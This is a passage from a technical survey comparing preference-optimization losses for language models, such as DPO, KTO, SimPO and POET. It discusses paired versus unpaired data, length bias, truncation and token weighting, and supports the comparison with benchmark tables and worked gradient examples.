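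Sorting can hide an error that comparing the two answers to each prompt would reveal. Suppose the good answer to prompt A scores 2 and the bad one scores 4, while the good answer to prompt B scores 5 and the bad one scores 1. The model ranks A's answers the wrong way round. After sorting, the good scores are 2 and 5 and the bad scores are 1 and 4, so the good score is higher by 1 at both ranks. With $\beta = 1$, AOT pushes both comparisons with a strength of 0.27. DPO would push A's pair with a strength of 0.88 and B's with 0.02.

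Melnyk and colleagues used each method to train Merlinite-7B, another Mistral derivative, on the same UltraFeedback data. A version of AOT that uses pairs sorts the trained model's chosen-to-rejected log-ratios and compares them with the reference model's.

| Method | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.1 | 45.2 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 53.9 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 52.0 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 53.1 |
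| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 51.8 |

The unpaired version scored 1.4 points higher than the paired one on AlpacaEval, a gap that chance could explain. In the same experiments, KTO leads DPO by 1.9 points on GSM8K, compared with 13.5 in the earlier table, and DPO scores higher on AlpacaEval. Melnyk and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for every method, while the earlier KTO result used 0.1, so different settings may explain part of the change.

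### What a shared prompt controls for

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. If both are proofs, their shared notation and difficulty cannot explain why one was preferred. In unpaired data, the good examples may be mostly poems and the bad ones mostly proofs because the model is worse at proofs. The labels then partly reflect the topic. For example, Melnyk and colleagues use data with one scored response per prompt, and label responses above the median score good and the rest bad. If a prompt rarely gets a high-scoring answer, its response will usually be labeled bad.

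Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), one of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with OTPO, shows what an unpaired loss adds. BCO trains the model's scores to classify responses as good or bad, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that its loss is an upper bound on DPO's. Write $a$ and $b$ for the good and bad responses' log-ratios times $\beta$, measured from a common threshold. Then

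$$-\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b) = \log\big(1 + e^{b-a} + e^{-a} + e^{b}\big) \;\ge\; \log\big(1 + e^{b-a}\big) = -\log\sigma(a-b)$$

The terms $e^{-a}$ and $e^{b}$, which DPO's loss lacks, also push the good response's score above the threshold and the bad one's below it. If the good response scores 5 and the bad one scores 3, DPO's loss is only 0.13, but the separate losses add up to 3.06. Nearly all of that comes from the level both scores share.

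This shared level seems to matter in practice. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of losses on the same pairs, with each loss tuned. Some, like DPO, subtract one response's score from the other's, while *pointwise* losses treat the two separately. Whether a loss subtracted the scores affected quality more than how it defined them, and no tuned method beat DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to score shifts shared by all responses to a prompt, which cancel in a subtraction. The pointwise losses they describe include APO-zero but not KTO.

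*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts can improve the quality of their labels, because the answers tend to differ more and are easier to rank. This result applies to collecting comparisons for a reward model, and it doesn't remove the effect of topic from separate good and bad labels.

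### The same responses with and without a partner

APO-zero allows a closer look at what happens when a pair is split. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, define its loss for a pair as

$$\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_r)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_c)\big)$$

Each term contains one response, so treating the two as separate examples changes only the scale of the total loss over the data set. The split version, APO-zero-unpaired, is KTO with a reference point of zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four data sets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows how much the model's score changed on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

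| The two responses | KTO, unpaired | APO-zero, unpaired | KTO, paired | APO-zero, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from other models | −2.7 | −3.7 | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| Both from the model itself | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| The model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| The model's answer and a separate one by GPT-4 Turbo | −4.7 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Neither unpaired method was better overall. KTO did better on the first and third data sets, while APO-zero-unpaired did slightly better on the other two, with a wider margin there on a later version of the benchmark. KTO took up to 60% longer to train because it has to estimate the KL term. APO-zero-unpaired skips this estimate, so it doesn't need mismatched responses from the batch, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

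Splitting the pairs had no consistent effect either. KTO's average rose on all four data sets, while APO-zero's rose on one and fell on three. APO-zero's largest fall, from 2.9 to −1.5, was on the revised answers. Its total loss is the same whether or not the pairs are split, so the difference must come from how training groups the examples, or from chance. A revised answer shares much of its text with the original, and the two responses' opposite effects on that text largely cancel if both are in the same update. After splitting, they are usually in different updates. But KTO should have the same problem, and its score on these data rose.

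Two studies from 2026 also built paired and unpaired data from one source. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, DPO pairs a program that passed its tests with one that failed, while KTO labels each program separately, so it can also use problems where every program passed or every program failed. The two methods differ by at most 0.012 on the seven reported scores, and KTO is ahead on five.

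*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer difficult questions through long series of web searches. Each training example can run to 128,000 tokens, and two attempts at a question may visit entirely different pages, so matching them token by token would make little sense. An attempt could be labeled bad because it gave a wrong answer, timed out, or kept searching after finding enough evidence. KTO produced a stronger and more stable model than DPO. Chen and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the two methods also differed in how they prepared and used the data.

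### TKTO: token scores without pairs

Unpaired training can also work on individual tokens. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (Kotoge and Sasaki, 2025) presents Token-level Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (TKTO), which trains a model that turns text into speech tokens. The Japanese word 辛い is pronounced *karai* when it means spicy and *tsurai* when it means hard, so the model has to choose the right reading from the context. A label for the whole recording gives little information about which tokens were wrong.

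TKTO trains one model with KTO on the original labels and another with the labels swapped, then uses their disagreement to set a weight $w^t$ for each token, with the formula from TIS-DPO. It applies KTO's value function to each token separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TKTO}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} w^t\, v^t, \qquad v^t = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta[s^t - z^t]\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta[z^t - s^t]\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

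The reference point $z^t$ is the KL divergence at that token's prefix, which is the average score of the tokens the model might produce next. A token's score therefore counts as a gain only if it exceeds that average, and the calculation uses no tokens from other responses. In practice, Kotoge and Sasaki estimate $z^t$ across a small batch, as in KTO.

The weights did pick out the ambiguous word. In bad recordings, the log-ratio between the two auxiliary models averaged −1.54 on that word's tokens and 0.12 over all tokens. Training the auxiliary models took about ten minutes on eight A100 processors.

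For the training data, GPT-5 wrote 5,000 sentences containing the word, and a speech model read each one five times in a female and a male voice. A recording with the right pronunciation and the fewest errors became the good example, and one with the wrong pronunciation and the most errors became the bad one. Only 10.5% of utterances had both, because the model tended to pronounce the word either correctly or incorrectly every time it read a given sentence. A similar Chinese experiment used 行, which can be read *xíng* or *háng*. The Japanese figures below are for the female voice. Character error rate measures how far a speech recognizer's transcript differs from the text, so lower is better.

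| Method | Training data | Japanese accuracy | Japanese character error rate | Chinese accuracy | Chinese character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | None | 0.683 | 0.128 | 0.645 | 0.024 |
| DPO | Paired | 0.706 | 0.120 | 0.682 | 0.021 |
| KTO | Paired | 0.654 | 0.066 | 0.712 | 0.026 |
| TKTO | Paired | 0.681 | 0.059 | 0.746 | 0.024 |
| KTO | Unpaired | 0.933 | 0.079 | 0.832 | 0.018 |
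| TKTO | Unpaired | 0.949 | 0.075 | 0.898 | 0.014 |

The unpaired loss can't explain the jump in Japanese accuracy from about 0.7 to over 0.9, because KTO uses the same loss in both of its rows and its accuracy still goes from 0.654 to 0.933 when the data change. The paired set had 1,500 samples and the unpaired set 9,000. The paired set is also, as Kotoge and Sasaki point out, a narrow, biased selection of borderline cases in which the model produced both pronunciations. The gap could come from having six times as much data, the wider variety of sentences, or both.

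On the same Japanese pairs, DPO was more accurate than KTO and TKTO for the female voice. For the male voice, TKTO was slightly more accurate than DPO, at 0.701 against 0.693. The unpaired losses had a clearer advantage on the Chinese pairs, where TKTO scored 0.746 and DPO 0.682. The token weights seem to help in both languages, since TKTO was more accurate than KTO on every training set, by 0.6 to 6.6 points.

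Paired data gave a lower character error rate than TKTO in Japanese, 0.059 against 0.075. This may be because both recordings in a pair contain the same sentence, so they differ in how clear the speech is and not in how difficult the text is. In Chinese, however, unpaired data gave the lower rate, 0.014 against 0.024, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

The paper's headline claims combine results from two models. Both figures match the results for the female voice, but the 39% improvement in accuracy is from the unpaired model and the 54% reduction in character errors is from the paired one. The unpaired model reduced character errors by 41%. All the experiments used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and tested one ambiguous word in each language.

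### Pairs or volume

Requiring pairs would discard almost 90% of the Japanese utterances. Pairs are scarce partly because each utterance has only five recordings. If a model mispronounces a word 5% of the time, five attempts have a 23% chance of including an error, and twenty have a 64% chance. More sampling can produce more pairs when an automatic check supplies the labels, but not when the data are ratings users have already given.

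*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) combines a small number of pairs with a large unpaired set. Its method, SSPO, beat a simpler approach that uses DPO on the pairs and ordinary likelihood training on the rest, which treats every unpaired response as good.

An experiment to separate the value of pairing from the value of more data would have to keep the responses the same. One way is to train two models with DPO, one on the original pairs and one on pairs made by shuffling the rejected responses. Each response would still follow its own prompt, but the two responses in a shuffled pair would answer different prompts. If the shuffled version did equally well, comparing responses to the same prompt would have no measurable benefit. If it did worse, the drop would measure how much unpaired data must make up for. Both versions would need the same batch size,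 and each would need to be tuned separately.

A simpler test for the Japanese data would be to train KTO on 1,500 of the 9,000 unpaired samples, with the same share of good and bad labels as in the paired set. Accuracy near 0.93 would mean that the variety of sentences mattered more than their number, while accuracy near 0.65 would suggest that the number mattered more. Neither result would show that the unpaired loss is better, because that would require KTO to beat a tuned DPO on the same 1,500 paired samples, which it did in Chinese but not in Japanese.

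## Do the gains come from position or from equal length?

A same-index method compares each chosen token with the rejected token at the same position. When the two responses differ in length, it usually drops the end of the longer one, as TBPO does, so both contribute the same number of tokens. An improvement could come from either the pairing or the equal length. Equal length is a strong candidate because DPO handles pairs of unequal length badly, and several methods correct this without pairing tokens.

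### DPO's length bias

Chosen responses are often longer than rejected ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen response and a smaller model wrote the rejected one. The chosen response was longer in 81% of pairs with Qwen3 models of 32 and 0.6 billion parameters, in 87% with two Gemma 2 models, and in only 48% with two OLMo 2 models. When the chosen response is usually longer, a model trained on the pairs can satisfy most of the labels just by writing more.

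DPO is also sensitive to length, because its margin is the difference between two sums that can have different numbers of terms. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 80, and every token scores +0.01. The margin is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2, although no token scores higher than any other. If every token scores −0.01, the margin is −1.2.

Researchers disagree about which case is typical. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that a longer chosen response inflates the margin and therefore dominates the update. But DPO's update shrinks as the margin grows, so an inflated margin would reduce the pair's influence. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for 1,000 pairs during DPO training. The loss was high when the chosen response was longer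 and low when it was shorter, which fits the negative case, in which DPO pushes hardest on the pairs that reward a longer answer.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (a different group from the one behind TIS-DPO), offer a derivation instead. They differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability and find that the less probable response has the larger derivative. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so they conclude that DPO updates long responses most strongly. That doesn't follow, because training changes the model's parameters, and $\nabla_\theta \pi = \pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi$. The factor $\pi$ cancels the $1/\pi$ in their derivative, so every token's gradient has the same multiplier, and the longer response gets more of the update only because it has more tokens.

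A difference in length between chosen and rejected responses can by itself badly damage a model. Lu and colleagues drew two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They used DPO to train Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each set separately. Its average over five benchmarks was 49.7 before DPO, 51.0 after training on the first set and 40.6 after training on the second. Training on the second set also lowered its accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, from 37% to 6%.

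### Five remedies

*SimPO* (2024) replaces DPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. The reward is

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

and training asks the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a set amount. Of the design choices that *SimPO* tests, removing the division by length does the most damage.

SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, uses DPO's token scores. It sums the scores of all tokens in the shorter response and of an equal number drawn at random from the longer one, then applies the DPO loss to the two sums. Each sampled token's score is still computed with its full original prefix. On the set with shorter chosen responses, SamPO averaged 49.7, so it prevented the collapse but did not improve on the untrained model.

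LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, keeps all of the longer response but multiplies the scores of tokens past the shorter response's length by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. D2PO, from Shao and colleagues, multiplies the score at position $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ around 0.98, so later tokens count less in both responses. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), which cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one and then trains with an unchanged DPO or SimPO loss.

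For a pair with 80 and 200 tokens, the token weights are:

| Method | 80-token response | 200-token response | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 each | 1 each | 80 and 200 |
| SimPO | 1/80 each | 1/200 each | 1 and 1 |
| SamPO | 1 each | 1 for 80 random tokens, 0 for the rest | 80 and 80 |
| LD-DPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1 each | 1 for the first 80, 0.5 for the rest | 80 and 140 |
| D2PO, $\gamma = 0.98$ | Falling from 1 to 0.2 | Falling from 1 to 0.02 | 40 and 49 |
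| POET with DPO | 1 each | 1 for the first 80, 0 for the rest | 80 and 80 |

The last column shows that D2PO, which its developers present as a method about position, also removes most of the length imbalance. SamPO best isolates the effect of equal length because it ignores position.

With $\alpha = 0$, LD-DPO is the same as POET with DPO. Liu and colleagues tried that setting before POET existed and found it too severe. The best values of $\alpha$ for instruction-tuned models were 0.3 for Llama 2 13B, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B. On Llama 3 8B, LD-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.0%, against 40.2% for DPO and 40.8% for SamPO, and its answers were 22% shorter than DPO's. Liu and colleagues infer that the end of a long response contains some information about preference. But they chose $\alpha$ from ten values and used only one setting for each of the other methods.

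### POET's results

Xiao and colleagues trained four models. The two base models had only basic fine-tuning and learned from UltraFeedback's original responses, which other models had written. The two instruction-tuned models learned from their own responses. The judge on AlpacaEval 2 was DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4 Turbo, so the win rates are not comparable with those from other papers.

| Model and loss | Length-controlled, full responses | Length-controlled, POET | Raw, full responses | Raw, POET |
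|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base, DPO | 12.9% | 24.7% | 10.6% | 17.7% |
| Mistral 7B base, SimPO | 20.0% | 24.2% | 18.0% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3 8B base, DPO | 16.9% | 28.4% | 14.4% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B base, SimPO | 28.0% | 33.8% | 25.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3 8B instruct, DPO | 65.9% | 70.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct, DPO | 78.4% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 72.2% |

The gains are much larger on the base models. On the instruction-tuned models, answers became 13% to 19% shorter and the raw win rate fell. Xiao and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop to the judge's bias toward long answers. But Llama 3 8B instruct also fell from 36.3% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, so the shorter answers may have left out something useful.

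The largest effect was on safety. After DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set in which the safer response is the chosen one, Mistral answered 45.2% of harmful requests safely. With POET it answered 82.1% safely, and Llama 3 8B went from 78.3% to 87.3%. Xiao and colleagues point out that a refusal is usually recognizable from its first words. They didn't run SamPO on this task, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from early tokens and how much from equal length.

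### Equal length without matched position

For AlpacaEval 2, that comparison exists. Xiao and colleagues trained the Mistral base model with SamPO and D2PO as well:

| Added to the loss | DPO: length-controlled | DPO: answer length | SimPO: length-controlled | SimPO: answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.9% | 1,569 | 20.0% | 1,777 |
| SamPO | 22.4% | 1,319 | 19.6% | 1,789 |
| D2PO | 15.1% | 1,925 | 12.5% | 1,127 |
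| POET | 24.7% | 1,401 | 24.2% | 1,939 |

With DPO, using equal numbers of random tokens from the chosen and rejected responses achieves 9.5 points of POET's 11.8-point gain. The choice of tokens could explain at most the remaining 2.3 points, and much of that difference could be due to chance. When Lu and colleagues repeated one SamPO run on Llama 3 8B with three random seeds, the length-controlled win rate varied by 1.1 points.

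SimPO already averages over length, so sampling equal numbers of tokens can add little, and SamPO leaves it unchanged. POET still adds 4.2 points to SimPO, and 5.8 on the Llama 3 base model, so this part of the gain must come from something other than equal length.

The gains may come from removing a length bias in SimPO's average. Xiao and colleagues found that early tokens have much lower log-probabilities than later ones, which are predicted from more context. Suppose the first 80 tokens of any response average −1.0 and later ones −0.5. An 80-token response then averages −1.0 and a 200-token response −0.7, so SimPO favours the longer one even if the two are equally good. A random sample of tokens keeps that gap, but cutting both responses to 80 tokens removes it. If this explanation is right, both averages need to cover the same range of positions, but the tokens within that range don't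 need to be paired. DPO should have less of this problem, because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability at each token.

Early tokens might also be more useful for training whatever the lengths. To test this, Xiao and colleagues cut each response to a percentage of its own length, which keeps the early part but preserves the ratio between the two lengths. They compared this with cutting both responses to the shorter length first and then shortening them further. The figures are length-controlled win rates for the Mistral base model:

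| Share kept | DPO, share of own length | DPO, share of shorter length | SimPO, share of own length | SimPO, share of shorter length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.1% | 23.5% | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 17.2% | 24.9% | 17.0% | 26.1% |
| 75% | 16.2% | 26.7% | 11.9% | 24.5% |
| 100% | 12.9% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 24.2% |

Keeping only the early part improves DPO by at most 4.3 points, while making the responses equal in length improves it by 7.7 to 11.8 points at every share. With SimPO, cutting each response to a share of its own length makes the model worse. The SimPO scores in that column vary by several points from row to row, which suggests that single runs are noisy and that small differences in this table mean little.

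In other experiments, early tokens mattered more. In Shao and colleagues' tests on models trained on their own responses, SamPO was within 0.4 points of DPO on two models and 1.8 points ahead on the third, so equal length made little difference. D2PO beat DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on the same models. Setting $\gamma$ above 1, so that late tokens counted for more, gave worse results than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

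D2PO beats SamPO in five of the six set-ups that Shao and colleagues report, but loses to it by 7.3 points in the DPO runs of Xiao and colleagues. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Xiao and colleagues trained DPO with 0.01, and if they also used that value for D2PO, whose token weights never add up to more than 50, the two groups tested very different versions of the method.

### What POET's theorem proves

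Xiao and colleagues support POET with a theorem that comparing two openings of equal length leads to the same best model as comparing complete responses. They score an opening of $k$ tokens by adding the reward earned so far to the value of the prefix reached. The telescoping derivation of Rafailov and colleagues turns that score into the sum of the first $k$ token scores plus the value of the prompt, which both responses share.

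The same algebra works if the two openings have different lengths. Cut the chosen response after $k$ tokens and the rejected one after $m$:

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_c^i + V_c^{k+1}\Big) - \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_r^j + V_r^{m+1}\Big) = \beta\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_c^i - \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_r^j\Big)$$

The proof treats each response separately, and only the prompt's value has to cancel. POET is the case $k = m$, and DPO is the case in which both responses run to their ends. Cutting the two responses at tokens 40 and 100 would be just as valid. Cutting each response to a share of its own length is also valid, but with DPO it scored about 8 to 11 points below equal cuts. The theorem covers both kinds of cut, so it can't explain why equal cuts do better, and the reason for choosing them is practical.

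The theorem also assumes labels that compare the openings themselves, including how well each is likely to continue, but preference data has labels only for finished responses. To check how often a cut would change the winner, Xiao and colleagues removed the end of the longer response, had a model write a new ending, and used the reward model ArmoRM to compare the result with the shorter response. The original ranking held in 91.4% of UltraFeedback pairs, and in 93.8% and 98.5% of pairs from two sets of Llama 3 8B's own responses. ArmoRM had also labelled the last set, which makes agreement more likely there.

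POET did not help on every data set. With SimPO on Llama 3 8B instruct, the results were:

| Preference data | Ranking preserved | Average reward difference (×100) | Change in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses, weaker reward model | 93.8% | 0.6 | −2.8 |
| The model's own responses, ArmoRM | 98.5% | 2.3 | +2.0 |
| More varied responses, ArmoRM | 98.9% | 2.9 | +2.9 |

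Xiao and colleagues conclude that POET works only if the ranking of the two responses stays the same after truncation. Their Mistral result complicates this, because UltraFeedback had the lowest consistency, at 91.4%, yet POET gained 4.2 points with SimPO and 11.8 with DPO on that data. The quality gap between the responses may predict the gains better. When the responses are close in quality, the pair gives little signal, and the removed text may contain much of it.

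### How early the preference appears

Xiao and colleagues also measured where in a response the quality difference arises. They cut 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had two models complete each opening several times, and scored the completions. Openings from chosen responses led to better completions than those from rejected responses, even when the openings were short. The gap widened as the openings got longer, but at a slowing rate.

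Qi and colleagues, whose reward models did nearly as well on half-responses as on full ones, found a similar pattern on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Training on the first 40% of each response in the Skywork preference data gave 76.4% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for full responses. Discarding the ends of responses raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 70% to 81% but lowered it on ordinary chat pairs from 81% to 70%.

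Both Qi and colleagues and Shao and colleagues show that DPO changes a model's next-token probabilities most at the start of a response. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because early tokens are less predictable, so the same push moves their probabilities further even if the label depends equally on every part of the text. Qi and colleagues provide more direct evidence with a decoding experiment in which a DPO model generates the first tokens and the reference model generates the rest. For a given total divergence from the reference model, this produced a higher reward than blending the two models throughout. Departing from the reference model evidently raises the reward most at the start of a response.

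However, early signals may be the wrong ones to learn. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data aligns only the first few tokens, so it can improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value.

Xiao and colleagues note that POET may fail on tasks where the end of the response decides its quality, such as math problems with a single final answer. Suppose a correct solution has 120 tokens and a wrong one has 90. POET cuts the correct solution to 90 tokens, which removes its final answer, but keeps the wrong answer in the rejected solution. If the two solutions had the same reasoning up to an arithmetic slip near the end, the chosen one would lose the step that made it better.

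They add that developers rarely use methods like DPO for such tasks. This is somewhat overstated, since Step-DPO targets mathematics and *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applies LD-DPO to reasoning models. LD-DPO with $\alpha$ above zero at least keeps the final answer in the loss. POET trained on general preference data had mixed effects on GSM8K. With DPO, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.5 points on the two Llama models but rose by 1.0 on Mistral and 3.1 on Gemma. With SimPO, it rose on all four models.

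### What index pairing has to beat

POET applies a single loss to the totals for the two responses, so the result is the same however their tokens are paired. Its gains therefore don't come from pairing tokens by index. However, a method that pairs by index and drops the longer response's unpaired tokens would also get any benefit that truncation provides.

The overlap can be large enough to matter for TBPO. On Mistral, TBPO-Q led DPO by 1.65 points in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, and POET raised DPO's average by 1.63 points, from 59.81 to 61.44, on a similar set of six benchmarks. On Llama 3 8B, TBPO-Q gained 4.1 points over DPO and POET gained 0.1 on the base model. The comparison is rough because the models had different fine-tuning. Still, it suggests that cutting responses to equal length could account for all of TBPO's lead over DPO on Mistral and almost none of it on Llama.

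A fair test of index pairing would compare it with DPO on responses cut to the shorter length, since full-length DPO has a handicap that the cut removes. A second baseline would use the same number of randomly chosen tokens, to show how much the early positions contribute. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a similar control for a different question, comparing the deletion of frequent words with the deletion of an equal number of random tokens. Matched position might explain a gain only if index pairing beat the truncated baseline with the same loss function and averaging.

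## Should training weight what responses share or where they differ?

Once the tokens of two responses are matched, training can emphasize the tokens that correspond or the ones that differ. OTPO, which matches tokens by meaning, gives more weight to those with a close counterpart in the other response. SALT, FIGA and TD-DPO, which align responses by edits, concentrate on the tokens that a revision changed. The two approaches rest on opposite assumptions about which tokens make one response better than the other.

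### The reasons for each weighting

Li and colleagues' majority-vote argument for weighting shared content depends on the same answer having many possible wordings. They expect it to hold best when the same model wrote both responses. The unshared tokens would then be mostly asides and matters of style.

The argument for weighting the differences is that text both responses share can't explain why one was preferred. If an editor corrects a dosage in a note and changes nothing else, the correction is the reason the edited note is preferred.

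Li, Yin and colleagues extend this argument to unedited responses with Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO). DPO raises the probability of a shared word in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one, and they argue that these updates cancel and slow learning. But when both responses open with the same words, the updates to those words cancel exactly and do no harm, so shared words can interfere only where they follow different prefixes.

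AAO gives each token a similarity $S$ between 0 and 1, based on how close its input embedding is to the nearest one in the other response. A small network sets two thresholds. Tokens above the upper one get a weight of $(1-S)^2$, tokens below the lower one get $1+S$, and the rest get 1. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3, a token with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a similarity of 0.2 has a weight of 1.2. A token with no similarity gets only 1, so the method mostly removes shared words and does little to emphasize the most distinctive ones. The printed formula for $S$ is also mistaken, because it rescales each token's similarities so that its best match scores 1, which would give every token a weight of zero. The description beside it suggests rescaling across all token pairs instead.

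On Llama 3.1 8B with basic fine-tuning, AAO had a length-controlled win rate of 28.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.5% for DPO and 27.5% for SimPO. It led SimPO by 0.6 to 0.9 points on all four models tested. On Arena-Hard, it led SimPO by 9 to 10 points on the two Llama models. Random token weights gave 19.1% on AlpacaEval 2, so uneven weights alone don't explain the result.

However, AAO also adds a loss term that raises the probability of the chosen response. The term is meant to help train the thresholds, but it could improve the model directly. When Dutulescu and colleagues ran AAO with fixed thresholds, it averaged 40.5 on eleven benchmarks, slightly below DPO's 41.0. The benchmarks were different, so this is only weak evidence that the extra term accounts for part of AAO's gain.

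### Do the data explain the split?

Each weighting could be right for a different kind of data. The shared text in a revised pair is what the editor left unchanged, while in two separate samples it is what the model wrote both times. TD-DPO's lead over OTPO on Qwen disappeared when the rewrites became broader, which fits this explanation.

AAO doesn't fit this pattern, because it was developed on UltraFeedback, where neither response is a revision of the other, and OTPO's largest gain also came from separate answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Some of the disagreement may come from who wrote the responses. The model in training wrote both of OTPO's responses, while other models wrote UltraFeedback's original ones, so what two responses share may mean something different in each case.

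The methods also differ in what they treat as shared. Suppose one response contains "The capital is Paris" and the other "The capital is Lyon", and the city decides the preference. An edit alignment marks the city as changed and raises its weight. OTPO may match the two cities because they have similar meanings and contexts, and so raise their weight too. AAO may also find them similar, but it would lower their weight. A useful weighting has to distinguish identical words from contrasting words that play the same role.

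### Gradient entanglement

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) analyze DPO's updates and explain more directly when shared words cause trouble. They show that training on the margin ties the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses together, which they call *gradient entanglement*.

Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise that log-probability fastest. The inner product $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ is large and positive when the two directions are similar. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

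$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_r \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the step size times $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$ and is always positive. The chosen response becomes more likely only if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_c\|^2$. The rejected response becomes less likely only if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_r\|^2$.

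Take a model with two parameters, a chosen gradient of (2, 0) and $C = 0.01$. Three different rejected gradients give these results:

| Rejected gradient | Inner product | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| (3, 1) | 6 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

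The difference grows every time, because it changes by $C\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which can't be negative. In the second row, though, the chosen response loses about 2% of its probability. The rejected response also loses probability, and what both lose goes to other responses, which nobody has judged. In the third row, the rejected response becomes more likely, which would be a serious failure if that response were harmful.

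When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarize Reddit posts, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. The rejected response's gradient often had the larger norm, which favours the case in the second row. DPO may contribute to this, since the gradient of a token's log-probability tends to grow as the token becomes less likely.

### One different word and a shared ending

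The gradient of a response is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the inner product contains a term for every combination of a chosen and a rejected token:

$$\langle g_c, g_r\rangle = \sum_i \sum_j \langle g_c^i, g_r^j\rangle$$

All the tokens interact, whatever their positions. Two methods can ignore alignment completely and still have this interaction.

Yuan and colleagues first work out the terms for one-token responses, using a simplified model that trains only its last layer and spreads its probability evenly over $n$ tokens. If $h$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers the last layer uses to make its prediction, the inner product of the two gradients is $-\|h\|^2/n$ and each squared gradient length is $\frac{n-1}{n}\|h\|^2$. With $n = 10$ and $\|h\|^2 = 1$, these are −0.1 and 0.9, so the chosen token becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The same is true of the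 last token when two longer responses differ only there.

The result changes when the responses differ by one word in the middle. In a second model, where training adjusts the scores at each position directly, the probabilities of the words before the difference don't change. The chosen word at the difference becomes more likely, but every shared word after it becomes less likely in the chosen response. The total drop is larger when the shared ending is longer.

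Suppose two words are equally probable at the point where the responses differ. Training raises the chosen word's log-probability by 1, in suitable units. Suppose also that the next shared word has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.6 after the rejected one, with only one alternative in each case. Training lowers that shared word's log-probability in the chosen response by 0.06. With 17 such words, the total loss is 1.02, which is more than the gain.

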